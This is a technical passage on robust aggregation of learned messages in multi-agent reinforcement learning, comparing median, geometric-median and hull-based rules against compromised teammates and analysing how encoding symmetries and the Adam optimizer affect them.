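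Yu and colleagues tested ADMAC on teams of five in three tasks, using four kinds of attack that differed from those in training. ADMAC did best overall. AME gave some protection but did poorly even without attacks. Yu and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on consensus, which keeps agents from using information that only one teammate has. This is expected given the condition on k, which permits only k = 1 for four incoming messages and one adversary.

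ADMAC also has difficulty with unique information, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge, because a receiver can't easily check a report about something it knows nothing about. Replacing the reliability network with a perfect classifier improved their results, so judging the messages remains the weak point. Unlike AME, ADMAC has no worst-case guarantee. It adds up the scores without trimming them, so a corrupted message that gets a high weight can dominate the decision. The adversaries in the AME tests had trained against the system over many episodes, but none of the four attacks on ADMAC came from such an adversary.

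### Whether the action space brings the dimension back

AME's median is a coordinate-wise rule, so the argument about √d applies again, with the number of coordinates in an action replacing d. If the honest proposals differ by up to w in each of L coordinates, the chosen action can be as much as w√L from an honest proposal. This distance is 1.4w for the two-number accelerations in the food task and 1.7w for the three-product inventories. It would be 4.5w for a robot with 20 joints, compared with 8w for vectors of 64 numbers. Sun and colleagues tested continuous actions of only two or three numbers, so their results provide little evidence about robots with many joints.

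Aggregating each coordinate separately can also produce a bad combination that no honest subset proposed. If some honest subsets propose (1, 0) and others propose (0, 1), AME's guarantee also permits (1, 1) and (0, 0). But unlike unbounded message vectors, actions usually have physical limits, such as a maximum acceleration, which cap the damage.

ADMAC works only with discrete actions, so a continuous action must be divided into steps, which quickly produces many options. An action made up of three numbers with five levels each has 125 combinations, more than the 64 numbers in the message, and one made up of six has 15,625. AME's votes would also spread over more options, making it harder for any action to reach the required number of votes.

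A long list of scores is less dangerous than a long message, however, if the receiver picks the action with the highest score. Suppose the receiver took the median score for each action, and an adversary could shift each median by at most δ. The adversary could then change the choice only to an action whose median was originally within 2δ of the highest, whether there were ten actions or 1,000. Keeping the error in each coordinate small is therefore enough in this case. ADMAC adds scores instead of taking medians, so it doesn't have this protection, but the two ideas look compatible.

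### Long messages chosen for robustness

*Towards High Semantic Fidelity* (October 2026) takes the opposite approach and uses long vectors to make messages more robust. It introduces hyperdimensional symbolic messages, which rely on the fact that random vectors with many coordinates are almost perpendicular to one another. With d coordinates, the cosine of the angle between two of them is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.18 for 32 coordinates and 0.06 for 256.

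The system assigns a vector to each object, attribute and value. A "bind" operation combines two vectors, such as "color" and "red", into one that resembles neither. A "bundle" operation adds several bound pairs, so that "color = red" and "shape = circle" fit into one vector of the same length. To read the color, a receiver reverses the binding with "color" and looks for the most similar value in a shared dictionary. Random noise rarely changes the answer, because only a small part of it points towards any particular wrong entry.

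Messages of 32 numbers worked poorly even without noise, because the different items were hard to tell apart. Messages of 128 numbers were enough for simpler tasks, and messages of 256 did clearly better in complex ones.

The tests changed every message by a limited amount, using three kinds of disturbance. One was random Gaussian noise. The other two used the receiver's gradients to find harmful changes, either in one step (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) or in five smaller steps (projected gradient descent, PGD). The table shows success rates in percent, with AME added to an existing communication system for comparison. In Hallway, agents have to reach a goal at the same time.

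| Task | Method | No attack | FGSM, strength 0.5 | PGD, strength 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, 5m_large | AME | 48.9 | 15.1 | 36.0 |
| StarCraft, 5m_large | Symbolic messages | 67.2 | 18.6 | 33.9 |
| StarCraft, 5z_vs_1ul | AME | 77.8 | 6.2 | 37.5 |
| StarCraft, 5z_vs_1ul | Symbolic messages | 79.0 | 25.1 | 58.5 |
| Hallway 4 | AME | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hallway 4 | Symbolic messages | 100.0 | 92.7 | 97.5 |
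| Hallway 5 | AME | 3.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hallway 5 | Symbolic messages | 100.0 | 90.2 | 100.0 |

The symbolic messages were very robust in Hallway but much less so in StarCraft. AME almost never succeeded in Hallway, even without an attack, because every message there is essential. That supports the earlier finding by Yu and colleagues, with a different task and underlying system.

A compromised sender differs from all of these disturbances because it can replace one message entirely and leave the others alone. It has the dictionary too, so it can encode a false position that every receiver will decode perfectly. Receivers combine messages in a weighted sum, with weights based on cosine similarity. Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector, so under the published formula a compromised sender can also multiply its message by 1,000, keep the same weight and dominate the sum.

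Decoding the messages before combining them might avoid this. For example, if eight teammates report the position of the same enemy, the receiver could decode each report and compute two coordinate-wise medians instead of 256. The receiver would then aggregate fewer numbers, and the long vectors would still protect each report from noise during transmission.

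## Whether the coordinates of a learned message mean anything

The coordinate-wise median compares the k-th number in one message with the k-th number in all the others. This makes sense if each number is a separate quantity, such as an enemy's horizontal position. But in a learned message, training determines what the numbers mean, and the same team could often have sent completely different numbers with the same effect.

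### One team, many encodings

Suppose the sender's last layer is linear, so it turns its hidden activations h into the message m = Wh + b. The receiver averages the incoming messages to get x, and its first layer computes Vx + c. Now choose any invertible matrix A with d rows and d columns. In every sender, replace W and b with AW and Ab, and in every receiver, replace V with VA⁻¹. Each message changes from m to Am and the average changes from x to Ax, so the receiver computes

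VA⁻¹(Ax) + c = Vx + c

exactly as before. The agents take the same actions and earn the same rewards, although every number they send may be different. For messages of 64 numbers, A has 4,096 entries, and almost any choice of entries gives an invertible matrix. Weighted averages like TarMAC's also survive the change, provided the keys that determine the weights stay the same.

The coordinate-wise median of the vectors Am is generally not A times the coordinate-wise median of the vectors m. So if a designer replaces averaging with the median in a trained team, the result depends on which of these equivalent encodings the training happened to produce.

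A rotation by 45 degrees is enough to show this. The table takes three messages, rotates them, aggregates them and rotates the result back.

| | Original | Rotated by 45 degrees | Rotated back |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Second message | (4, 2) | (4.24, −1.41) | (4, 2) |
| Third message | (2, 6) | (5.66, 2.83) | (2, 6) |
| Average | (2, 2.67) | (3.30, 0.47) | (2, 2.67) |
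| Coordinate-wise median | (2, 2) | (4.24, 0) | (3, 3) |

The average is the same either way, but the median is (2, 2) in one encoding and (3, 3) in the other. If the receiver brakes whenever the first number exceeds 2.5, the team brakes only when the median is (3, 3), even though both versions of the team behaved identically with averaging.

In the running example, the honest messages have the same distribution in every direction, so no set of axes is better than any other. The choice of axes still changes the median, because two unrelated sets give errors that are nearly at right angles. Even without an attack, each error is about 2.08, so the two medians are about 2.08 × √2 = 2.9 apart.

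A receiver could also apply a secret random rotation to the messages before taking the median, but this helps only a little. A very large corrupted message still lies outside the honest range in almost every rotated coordinate, so the median still shifts by about 1.41. But the adversary can no longer match the signs of the coordinates, so only about 80% of the shift, or 1.1, goes in the direction it wants.

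### What can tie a message to its axes

The argument above requires linear layers at both ends of the channel. Many networks end a layer with an activation function, which changes each number separately. ReLU, a common one, replaces negative numbers with zero, so it turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). The rotation in the table turns (1, −1) into (0, −1.41), which ReLU turns into (0, 0), and no receiver can recover (1, 0) from (0, 0). Singh (2026) proves in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* that a fixed function applied to each number separately must be linear if applying it before or after any rotation gives the same result. Singh uses this to classify the rules that update a network's weights, but the mathematics also applies to activation functions.

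Even with an activation function, a network can encode the same message in different ways. It can reorder the coordinates. With ReLU, the sender can multiply a coordinate by any positive number and the receiver can divide by it. With tanh, which maps every number into the range from −1 to 1, the sender can flip a coordinate's sign and the receiver can flip it back. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean give equivalent answers in all of these encodings. CommNet's messages are hidden states, which typically come directly from such functions, so the rotation argument is much weaker for them than for messages from a linear layer.

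A limited channel has a similar effect. If it clips every number to between −1 and 1, it transmits (1, 1) unchanged. Rotating (1, 1) first gives (1.41, 0), which the channel clips to (1, 0), and rotating back gives (0.71, 0.71). Discrete symbols, like those DIAL uses after training, make the message depend even more on its axes. If each coordinate is a single bit, the median is a majority vote on that bit.

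Training with the median also makes the axes matter, because the team's reward then depends on them. With eight messages, backpropagation splits each coordinate's gradient between the two senders whose values are in the middle, and the other six get none for that coordinate. The receiver also learns to act on medians, so a constant gap between the median and the average does no harm.

### Adam and the choice of axes

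Even with linear layers and plain averaging, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights) can favor particular axes. Gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam, the usual choice for large networks, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the typical size of that weight's gradients.

SignGD, a simplified version of Adam, keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient. For a gradient of (1, 0), it takes a step of length 1. Rotating that gradient by 45 degrees gives (0.71, −0.71), and the step length becomes 1.41. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (Xie, Mohamadi and Li, 2024) proves that the path of gradient descent rotates with the axes, while Adam's path generally does not.

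If the starting weights are independent normal draws with equal variance, every rotation of the starting point is equally likely. With linear layers, averaging and gradient descent, every rotation of the trained message encoding is also equally likely, so the coordinate axes are no more meaningful than random directions. This conclusion does not follow if Adam replaces gradient descent.

Singh studies models that depend on two weight matrices only through their product. A message channel with linear ends has this form because, apart from the constant terms, the receiver's computation depends only on the product VW. An attention head in a transformer also has this form. It scores how relevant one item is to another by multiplying a "query" vector by a "key" vector, and applying the same rotation to both vectors leaves every score unchanged.

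To test whether training respects this symmetry, Singh trained pairs of small transformers to add numbers modulo 47, using the same data in the same order for both networks in a pair. Each network had two layers, four heads per layer and internal vectors of 64 numbers. In the test pairs, both networks initially computed exactly the same function, but Singh had rotated the query and key weights of each head in one of them. In the control pairs, the only initial difference was a random change of size 10⁻⁷ in the weights, to show how much rounding errors alone would make two networks diverge.

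With Adam, outputs within the test pairs differed after the first step by four orders of magnitude more than those within the control pairs. By the end of training, the products of the test pairs' query and key weights differed by 56%. The test pairs stayed as close as the control pairs when trained with gradient descent or with scalar-Adam, which adapts a single step size for all the weights. The results were the same for every random seed and depth that Singh tried.

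Adam may also affect how many directions a message varies in. In a separate test, Singh compared nine optimizers on recovering a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from incomplete measurements. Adam's solutions had an effective rank, computed from their singular values, of 14.5, compared with 5.4 for scalar-Adam. Adam's error was 0.57, and scalar-Adam's was 0.20. A version that restored the rotation symmetry but kept separate step sizes for different weights closed only about 30% of the gap in error, so most of the gap came from the separate step sizes and not from the broken symmetry. If learned messages behave similarly, training with Adam would spread them over more directions, which would raise the √r penalty.

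Other studies have rotated the axes in which Adam works. Xie and colleagues found that this made Adam train the language model GPT-2 much more slowly, and even more slowly than a version of gradient descent that isn't affected by rotation. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) reports a slowdown of 16% for GPT-2 and 96% for an image-recognition transformer. ResNet-50, an older kind of image network, barely slowed down.

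Maes and colleagues also tested narrower rotations, which are closer to re-encoding a message. Rotating a message mixes the weights leaving each hidden unit in the sender with one another, and does the same to the weights arriving at each unit in the receiver. Of the two, only mixing the weights that leave a unit did significant harm in their tests. Adam's dependence on the choice of axes may therefore come mostly from the sender.

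A small rotation of the data can change the kind of solution Adam finds. In *How do simple rotations affect the implicit bias of Adam?* (DePavia, Charisopoulos and Willett, 2025), a small network trained with Adam to separate two classes of points in the plane learned a curved boundary close to the best possible one. When the data were rotated by π/32, less than six degrees, the network learned a straight line that did worse than the one gradient descent learned. DePavia and colleagues restored the curved boundary by first rotating the weights to axes computed from the gradients.

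### Axes can matter without meaning anything

These results show that training with Adam depends on the axes, but they don't show that any single coordinate stands for something a person could name. As Singh points out, Adam behaves the same way if coordinates are swapped or their signs are flipped, so it doesn't assign any coordinate a role in advance. Maes and colleagues found that GPT-2 trained faster with axes computed from its gradients than with the standard ones. So the standard axes can be better for training than random axes without being the natural ones for the task.

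Singh's pairs of networks suggest the same thing. In a related experiment on fine-tuning, pairs trained with Adam also split at the first step but ended with similar errors on new data. If two encodings work about equally well, the axes of either needn't correspond to the facts the network learned.

Interpretable coordinates wouldn't necessarily help the median. Suppose each of seven honest teammates knows one fact that the others don't, and each fact has its own coordinate out of 64. The first teammate sends 8 in the first coordinate and 0 everywhere else, the second sends 8 in the second coordinate, and so on. The average has 8/7 in each of the seven coordinates, so its length is 3.02. The median is 0 in every coordinate, so it loses all seven facts, and its error (its distance from the average) is 3.02 even without an attack. Randomly rotating the messages spreads each fact over all 64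 coordinates, and the median's error falls to about 2.08.

The median suits a coordinate that encodes the position of an object everyone can see, but not an equally interpretable coordinate that encodes information only one teammate has.

### The geometric median

A receiver can avoid the rotation problem by using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the messages. Rotations don't change distances, so the geometric median rotates with the messages. For the three messages in the table, both encodings give (2.73, 2.42) once the rotation is undone.

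We can picture each message pulling on a point with the same force, however far away it is. The geometric median is the point where these pulls cancel out. A corrupted message a million units away pulls no harder than a nearby one, so one bad message can't drag the median arbitrarily far.

The √d factor remains, however, because long honest messages are far from their average. If the point moves a distance s from that average, an honest message at distance r pulls it back with a force of only about s/r, since most of its pull is sideways. In the running example, r is about 7.5, and seven honest messages have to balance a corrupted one that pulls with a force of 1, so 7s/7.5 = 1 and s is about 1.07. Longer messages increase both r and the shift.

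| Coordinates d | Shift of the geometric median | Shift of the coordinate-wise median | Shift of the trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1.07 | 1.41 | 1.80 |
| 1,024 | 4.28 | 5.64 | 7.21 |

For the running example, the geometric median is still the best of these rules. Under this attack, it is typically about 1.1 from the honest average, compared with 1.92 for the trimmed mean and 2.24 for the coordinate-wise median. The honest messages are all nearly the same distance from their average, so apart from the shift caused by the attack, the geometric median almost coincides with that average.

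Diakonikolas and Kane explain that even in large samples, an adversary can produce the √d factor by putting all the corrupted vectors in the same direction from the mean. *The Geometric Median and Applications to Robust Mean Estimation* (2023) states its bounds on the sampling error in terms of the total variance, which usually grows with d.

Rotation-equivariance is therefore not enough to remove the dimension factor, but it does not cause the factor either. Dalalyan and Minasyan, in *All-In-One Robust Estimator of the Gaussian Mean*, construct a rotation-equivariant estimator for normal data that runs in polynomial time and has the smallest possible error up to a logarithmic factor.

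### Rescaling the coordinates

Besides rotating messages, an invertible matrix can multiply their coordinates by different numbers, and the receiver can compensate by dividing its weights by those numbers. This multiplies the coordinates of the coordinate-wise median by the same numbers, but generally not those of the geometric median.

If the sender multiplies the second coordinate of the same three messages by 10, the geometric median becomes (4, 20), which in the original units is the second message, (4, 2). If the sender multiplies the first coordinate by 10 instead, the geometric median in the original units is the third message, (2, 6). The coordinate-wise median in the original units is (2, 2) with or without either rescaling.

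Spectral rules have the same weakness, because rescaling changes the direction in which the messages vary most. In the earlier example with four honest messages and a corrupted one at (5, 5), SMEA left out an honest message and had an error of 1.25. If we double the first number in every message, SMEA leaves out the corrupted message and returns the honest average exactly. Other rescalings could increase the error.

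A filter with a variance threshold can also become much too permissive. If honest messages have variance 1 in every direction and the sender multiplies one coordinate by 10, the largest directional variance becomes 100. The receiver then has to raise its threshold a hundredfold to avoid removing honest messages. This lets an adversary shift the average 10 times as far in the other 63 coordinates, where the honest variance is still 1.

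| Rule | Survives rotation | Survives rescaling of single coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Yes | Yes |
| Coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean | No | Yes |
| Geometric median, spectral filters and SMEA | Yes | No |

Every invertible matrix is the product of a rotation, a rescaling of individual coordinates and another rotation (possibly with a reflection). A robust rule that commuted with both rotations and rescalings would therefore commute with every invertible matrix.

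### The cost of full symmetry

Statisticians call a rule affine-equivariant if its output changes in the same way as its inputs under every invertible matrix and every constant shift. Euclidean distance isn't a suitable way to judge such a rule, because rescaling changes it. The usual choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures an error x relative to the covariance matrix Σ of the honest messages:

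√(xᵀΣ⁻¹x)

Along any principal direction of the spread, the Mahalanobis length of an error is its size in standard deviations. The four messages from the introduction to covariance have variance 9 along one diagonal and 1 along the other. An error of (1, 1) has a Euclidean length of 1.41 but a Mahalanobis length of only 1.41/3 = 0.47, because the honest messages vary widely in that direction. An error of (1, −1) has length 1.41 by both measures. The Mahalanobis distance is the same in every encoding of the messages.

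Chen and Cherapanamjeri (2023), in *Statistical Barriers to Affine-equivariant Estimation*, prove that robustness in this distance comes at a price. They assume only that the honest distribution has a mean and a covariance matrix, neither of which the receiver knows. If the corrupted fraction ε is below 1/(d + 1), then for any estimator there are honest distributions for which the error is at least

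½ × √(dε/(1 − dε))

with a probability of at least 1/(d + 1), however many messages arrive. For small ε, this is of order √(dε), whereas the best possible Euclidean error is of order √ε when the largest directional variance is 1. For d = 64 and ε = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.67 standard deviations, while √ε is 0.1. The result covers every estimator that we judge by Mahalanobis distance, whether or not it is affine-equivariant.

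Chen and Cherapanamjeri also construct an affine-equivariant estimator that nearly achieves this bound. It averages the data in batches, then searches for a point whose distance from the center in every direction is small relative to the spread in that direction. The Tukey median, which avoids the dimension factor for normal data, can have a much larger error here because it doesn't account for the spread. In one of their examples, its error is at least √d/2 standard deviations even without corruption, or 4 for 64 coordinates.

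If the corrupted fraction is 1/(d + 1) or more, where d is the number of coordinates, no estimator can guarantee a finite error, measured in standard deviations of the honest messages. For two coordinates this fraction is 1/3. If one of three messages is corrupted, the two honest ones lie on a line and don't vary at right angles to it, so any estimate off that line is infinitely many standard deviations away. The receiver doesn't know which two messages are honest, and no point lies on all three lines that join pairs of messages. For messages of 64 numbers, the limit is 1/65, so one bad message in eight is far above it.

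For a team of eight, full symmetry rules out everything except the plain average and useless multiples of it, such as always returning zero. Eight messages of 64 numbers are almost always linearly independent, so some invertible matrices leave all eight in place and move every point that isn't a weighted sum of them. The answer must therefore be a weighted sum of the messages. Another invertible matrix swaps two messages and leaves the other six in place. The receiver still has the same eight messages, so a rule that ignores who sent what must return the same answer, which means the two swapped messages have equal weight. Since any two messages can be swapped, all eight must have the same weight, including the corrupted one.

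*Some facts about functionals of location and scatter* proves that, for any number of vectors with at least two coordinates, the average is the only rule that is also equivariant under matrices that aren't invertible, such as one that deletes a coordinate.

Robust affine-equivariant medians do exist when there are many more messages than coordinates. *A practical affine equivariant multivariate median* (Hettmansperger and Randles, 2002) proposes one that reduces to the ordinary median when each message is a single number. Durre and Paindaveine describe a family of estimators that includes both the geometric median and the Oja median. The Oja median minimizes the total volume of the simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three) that it forms with groups of d messages, where d is the number of coordinates, while the geometric median minimizes the total distance to the messages.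 Multiplying the messages by an invertible matrix scales all of these volumes by the same factor, so the matrix transforms the Oja median in the same way as the messages. With 64 numbers per message, however, a single simplex requires 64 messages.

### Whitening with trusted messages

These limits apply to a receiver that has only the incoming messages. If it also has messages from clean runs, it can estimate the covariance matrix Σ of honest messages in advance and multiply each incoming message by Σ^(−1/2). This is called whitening, and it gives honest messages a variance of 1 in every direction. The receiver then aggregates the whitened messages and multiplies the result by Σ^(1/2) to undo the whitening.

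If the team had used a different encoding, the clean runs would have produced a different Σ, and the whitened messages would have differed only by a rotation or reflection. This does not affect the geometric median or spectral filters, so after whitening they give the same answer in every encoding. The coordinate-wise median still depends on the rotation.

A covariance matrix for 64 coordinates has 2,080 distinct entries, so whitening requires far more than the eight messages a receiver gets in one step. A simulator can easily supply them. A 50-step episode gives the receiver 400 messages, though messages from the same episode aren't independent. The covariance estimate can still be inaccurate if the team later meets situations that were rare in the clean runs.

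The receiver can't simply whiten each new batch by its own covariance. Tyler, Yi and Nordhausen (2023), in *Robust and Resistant Regularized Covariance Matrices*, cite a limit on how much corruption any affine-equivariant covariance estimate can withstand. With n honest d-dimensional vectors in general position, the estimate's breakdown point is at most (n − d + 1)/(2n − d + 1). For 64 coordinates, this limit is 9% with 70 honest messages, and with seven it allows no corruption.

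Tyler's shape matrix is one of the best-known robust alternatives. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) explains that it uses only the directions of the messages from their center, and that whitening with it spreads these directions evenly. A few messages extremely far from the center therefore can't distort it. But according to Tyler and colleagues, estimators of this type withstand a corrupted fraction of at most 1/d, so they still need almost entirely clean data when d is large. Tyler and colleagues get much better resistance by pulling the estimate towards equal variance in every direction, but the estimator is then no longer affine-equivariant.

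Whitening also changes how far an adversary can shift the geometric median in each direction. Suppose honest messages have a standard deviation of 1 in three directions and 0.01 in the other 61. Without whitening, one far-off message in eight can shift the median by about 0.3 along one of the three wide directions, and by about 0.18, or 18 standard deviations, along a narrow one. With whitening, the limit is about 1.1 standard deviations in every direction. This helps greatly if the receiver's network amplifies the narrow directions. If the network's decisions depend only on the three wide directions, however, whitening lets the adversary shift them almost four times as far.

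## How many teammates keep the result among the honest messages

Unlike the coordinate-wise median, a weighted average of the honest messages stays the same in every encoding. We might therefore want the receiver's result to lie in the convex hull of the honest messages, which is the set of all their weighted averages.

The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean give a weaker guarantee. At least one of the f + 1 smallest values in a column is honest, and so is at least one of the f + 1 largest. After the receiver discards the f smallest and f largest values, every remaining value therefore lies between two honest values, and the result lies in the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the honest messages. This requires only 2f + 1 messages, regardless of their dimension. Cambus and Melnyk (2023), in *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols*, call this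 guarantee box validity and the stronger one convex validity.

The box can be much larger than the hull. In the running example, a corner of the box is typically about 11.5 from the honest average, while the honest messages are about 7.4 from it. The box also depends on the choice of axes, which may be arbitrary in a learned message.

### Three probability vectors and a faulty sender

Vaidya and Garg (2013), in *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, give a small example of what the box guarantee does not cover. Three honest agents each send a probability vector, and a fourth, faulty agent sends zeros.

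| | First number | Second number | Third number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest message A | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Honest message B | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Honest message C | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Faulty message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Median and trimmed mean | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Honest average | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Each 1/6 is within the honest range for its column, but the three add up to 1/2, so the result is not a probability vector. It is also outside the hull of A, B and C, because every weighted average of them adds up to 1. Rejecting messages that don't add up to 1 would not solve the problem. If the faulty agent sends the valid probability vector (0, 0, 1), the median and trimmed mean are both (1/6, 1/6, 5/12), which adds up to 3/4.

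A policy that learned to act on plain averages of such messages has only received vectors that add up to 1. Suppose one unit in its first layer computes 10 times the sum of the three numbers, minus 10. The unit's output was 0 throughout training, so it never hurt performance and there was no reason for training to remove it. Given (1/6, 1/6, 1/6), the unit outputs −5, which has an unpredictable effect on the agent's action. If the team trains with the median from the start, the policy receives medians of honest messages, but perhaps not the combinations that an attacker can produce.

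A designer who knows the rule that the honest messages obey can repair the result. Dividing (1/6, 1/6, 1/6) by its sum gives (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), which happens to be the honest average. Nobody has written down the rules for learned messages, but the hull guarantee preserves some of them automatically, which makes it attractive. Vaidya and Garg point out that if every honest vector belongs to some convex set, such as the feasible solutions of many optimization problems, so does every point in the hull. The guarantee doesn't preserve other kinds of rule. If all honest messages have length 1, for example, their averages are usually shorter, although a policy trained on averages has already been trained on such shorter vectors.

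A result outside the hull doesn't necessarily have a large error, either. The point (1/6, 1/6, 1/6) is 0.29 from the honest average, closer than A, B and C, which are in the hull but each 0.41 away.

### Why the number of messages grows with their length

Suppose a receiver gets n messages and knows only that at most f are corrupted. Any n − f of them could then be the honest ones, so Cambus and Melnyk conclude that the result must lie in the hull of every subset of n − f messages. If it were outside the hull of one subset, the guarantee would fail whenever that subset was the honest one. The intersection of these hulls is called the safe area.

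Vaidya and Garg's theorem implies that a safe area exists for every possible set of messages if and only if

n ≥ (d + 1)f + 1

To see why fewer messages can fail, take f = 1 and n = d + 1. Let each of the first d messages have a 1 in a different coordinate and 0 everywhere else, and let the last message be all zeros. For d = 2, the messages are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0), which are the corners of a triangle.

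If the receiver leaves out the message with a 1 in coordinate k, every remaining message has 0 there, and so does every point in their hull. A point that lies in all d of these hulls must therefore be 0 in every coordinate. But if the receiver leaves out the all-zero message, the coordinates of every point in the hull add up to 1, so no point lies in all d + 1 hulls. In the triangle, the three hulls are its sides, and no point is on all three. For larger f, the same argument applies with f identical messages at each corner, (d + 1)f in total, if the receiver leaves out all the messages at one corner at a time.

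One more message is always enough. For f = 1, this follows from ordinary linear algebra. Given d + 2 messages x₁, x₂, …, look for numbers c₁, c₂, …, not all zero, such that

c₁ + c₂ + … = 0 and c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = 0

The second equation stands for d equations, one per coordinate, so there are d + 1 equations in d + 2 unknowns, and a nonzero solution exists. If we move the terms with negative coefficients to the other side and divide both sides by the sum of the positive coefficients, each side becomes a weighted average of a different group of messages, and the two averages are the same point. Any one message belongs to at most one of the groups, so if it is left out, the point is still in the hull of the rest. For four messages at the corners of a square, the groups are the two pairs of opposite corners, and the point is where the diagonals cross.

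For larger f, Vaidya and Garg use Tverberg's theorem that any (d + 1)f + 1 points in d dimensions can be divided into f + 1 groups whose hulls share a point. Removing f messages breaks up at most f groups, so at least one group stays complete, and its hull contains the shared point. That point is therefore in the hull of every subset of n − f messages, including the honest subset. Their example is the seven corners of a heptagon with f = 2, which can be divided into a triangle and two line segments that share a point.

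The factor d + 1 comes from Helly's theorem, which says that if every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d dimensions share a point, then all the sets do. Boxes with parallel sides all share a point if every two of them overlap, which is why the box guarantee takes 2f + 1 messages instead of (d + 1)f + 1. The number of sets that must be checked together, d + 1 for convex sets and 2 for boxes, is called the Helly number. Nowak and Rybicki (2019), in *Byzantine Approximate Agreement on Graphs*, show that it also determines how many participants are needed when the values are points on a graph or in another finite structure.

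### Eight messages and sixty-six

With d = 64 and one possible adversary (f = 1), a receiver needs 66 messages for the hull guarantee. With two possible adversaries, it needs 131. A receiver with eight messages can have the guarantee only if the messages are very short.

| Possible adversaries among eight messages | Longest message with a guaranteed safe area |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 numbers |
| 2 | 2 numbers |
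| 3 | 1 number |

In the running example, the safe area is almost always missing, not just in rare worst cases. Eight random vectors of 64 numbers almost always form the corners of a seven-dimensional simplex, so the hulls of the eight subsets have no common point.

The number of teammates needed depends on how many directions the messages span, however, rather than how many coordinates they have. If the seven honest messages vary in at most five directions, adding one corrupted message makes at most six, and eight messages are enough to guarantee a safe area in six dimensions. The messages that varied in only three directions, in the earlier comparison with the running example, would therefore have a safe area despite their 64 coordinates. This requires the honest messages to have exactly zero variance in every other direction, which is unlikely for the output of a trained network. A designer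 could also shorten the vectors before aggregating them, for example by aggregating proposed actions.

### When several receivers have to agree

Vaidya and Garg studied a harder problem, in which every honest agent has its own vector and all of them must agree on one result. Without the agreement requirement, an agent could get a point in the honest hull by returning its own vector, which it knows to be honest, and ignoring its teammates. The argument above doesn't need agreement because the receiver has no reason to trust any of the n messages more than the others.

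To agree, the honest agents must first establish a common set of messages, because a compromised agent can send different vectors to different teammates. This requires at least 3f + 1 agents. If messages can be delayed indefinitely, an agent can't tell whether a silent teammate is faulty or slow. Exact agreement is then impossible, and even approximate agreement requires more agents.

| Requirement | Minimum number | For d = 64, f = 1 |
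|---|---|---|
| One receiver, result in the box | 2f + 1 messages | 3 |
| One receiver, result in the hull | (d + 1)f + 1 messages | 66 |
| Exact agreement in the hull, no long delays | The larger of 3f + 1 and (d + 1)f + 1 agents | 66 |
| Approximate agreement in the hull, unlimited delays | (d + 2)f + 1 agents | 67 |
| The same with a simpler exchange of messages | (d + 4)f + 1 agents | 69 |

For long messages, the hull guarantee accounts for nearly all of the teammates needed, and agreement adds few more. Teammates who each choose their own action don't usually need identical results.

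### Finding a point in the safe area

If there are enough messages, the receiver can find a suitable point with a linear program, a standard type of problem in which all the equations and inequalities are linear. The unknowns are the d coordinates of the result z and, for each subset T of n − f messages, one weight per message. The program requires that, for every T:

- z equals the weighted sum of the messages in T,
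- the weights for T add up to 1, and
- none of the weights is negative.

For eight messages of six numbers and f = 1, Vaidya and Garg's formulas give a problem with 62 unknowns and 112 constraints, which a computer can solve almost instantly. For 66 messages of 64 numbers, there are 4,354 unknowns and 8,580 constraints. With two adversaries (f = 2) and 131 messages, the 8,515 subsets bring the number of unknowns to about 1.1 million. The method is practical for small f, but the amount of computation grows quickly as f increases.

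When f = 1, the receiver can avoid the linear program by solving the d + 1 equations from the proof. Vaidya and Garg knew of no comparably fast way to find Tverberg's point for larger f in arbitrary dimensions. The linear program doesn't need to find that point, since any point in the safe area will do.

### Asking for slightly less

Xiang and Vaidya (2018), in *Relaxed Byzantine Vector Consensus*, tried to reduce the number of agents needed by weakening the hull guarantee. One version requires only that, for every choice of k coordinates, the result lie in the hull of the honest messages when both are restricted to those coordinates. This is the box guarantee when k = 1, but k = 2 already takes (d + 1)f + 1 messages, as many as the full hull guarantee.

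A version of their proof with four messages of three numbers each shows why. Let the messages be (1, 1, 1), (0, 1, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (−1, −1, −1), any one of which may be corrupted. Each row of the table leaves out one message and gives a condition that the other three all satisfy, so the result must satisfy it too.

| Message left out | Condition on the result |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | The first number is at most 0 |
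| (0, 1, 1) | The second number is at most the first |
| (0, 0, 1) | The third number is at most the second |
| (−1, −1, −1) | The third number is 1 |

The first three conditions imply that the third number is at most 0, which contradicts the last condition. Each condition involves at most two coordinates, so checking pairs of coordinates is enough to rule out every possible result.

Allowing the result to be a fixed distance δ outside the hull doesn't help either, because the messages in the simplex example can be made so large that δ becomes negligible. Xiang and Vaidya had more success with a distance that depends on how far apart the honest messages are. For f = 1 and between 4 and d + 1 messages, they prove that some point is always within

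(largest distance between two honest messages) / (n − 2)

of the honest hull. For eight messages, that is a sixth of the largest distance. When the messages form a simplex, the point is the center of the largest sphere that fits inside it. In the running example, the honest messages are all about 11.3 apart. If they were exactly that far apart, the formula would give 1.9, and working out the size of the sphere lowers the limit to about 1.2, whatever the adversary sends. A receiver with eight messages can therefore get quite close to the hull without 58 more teammates.

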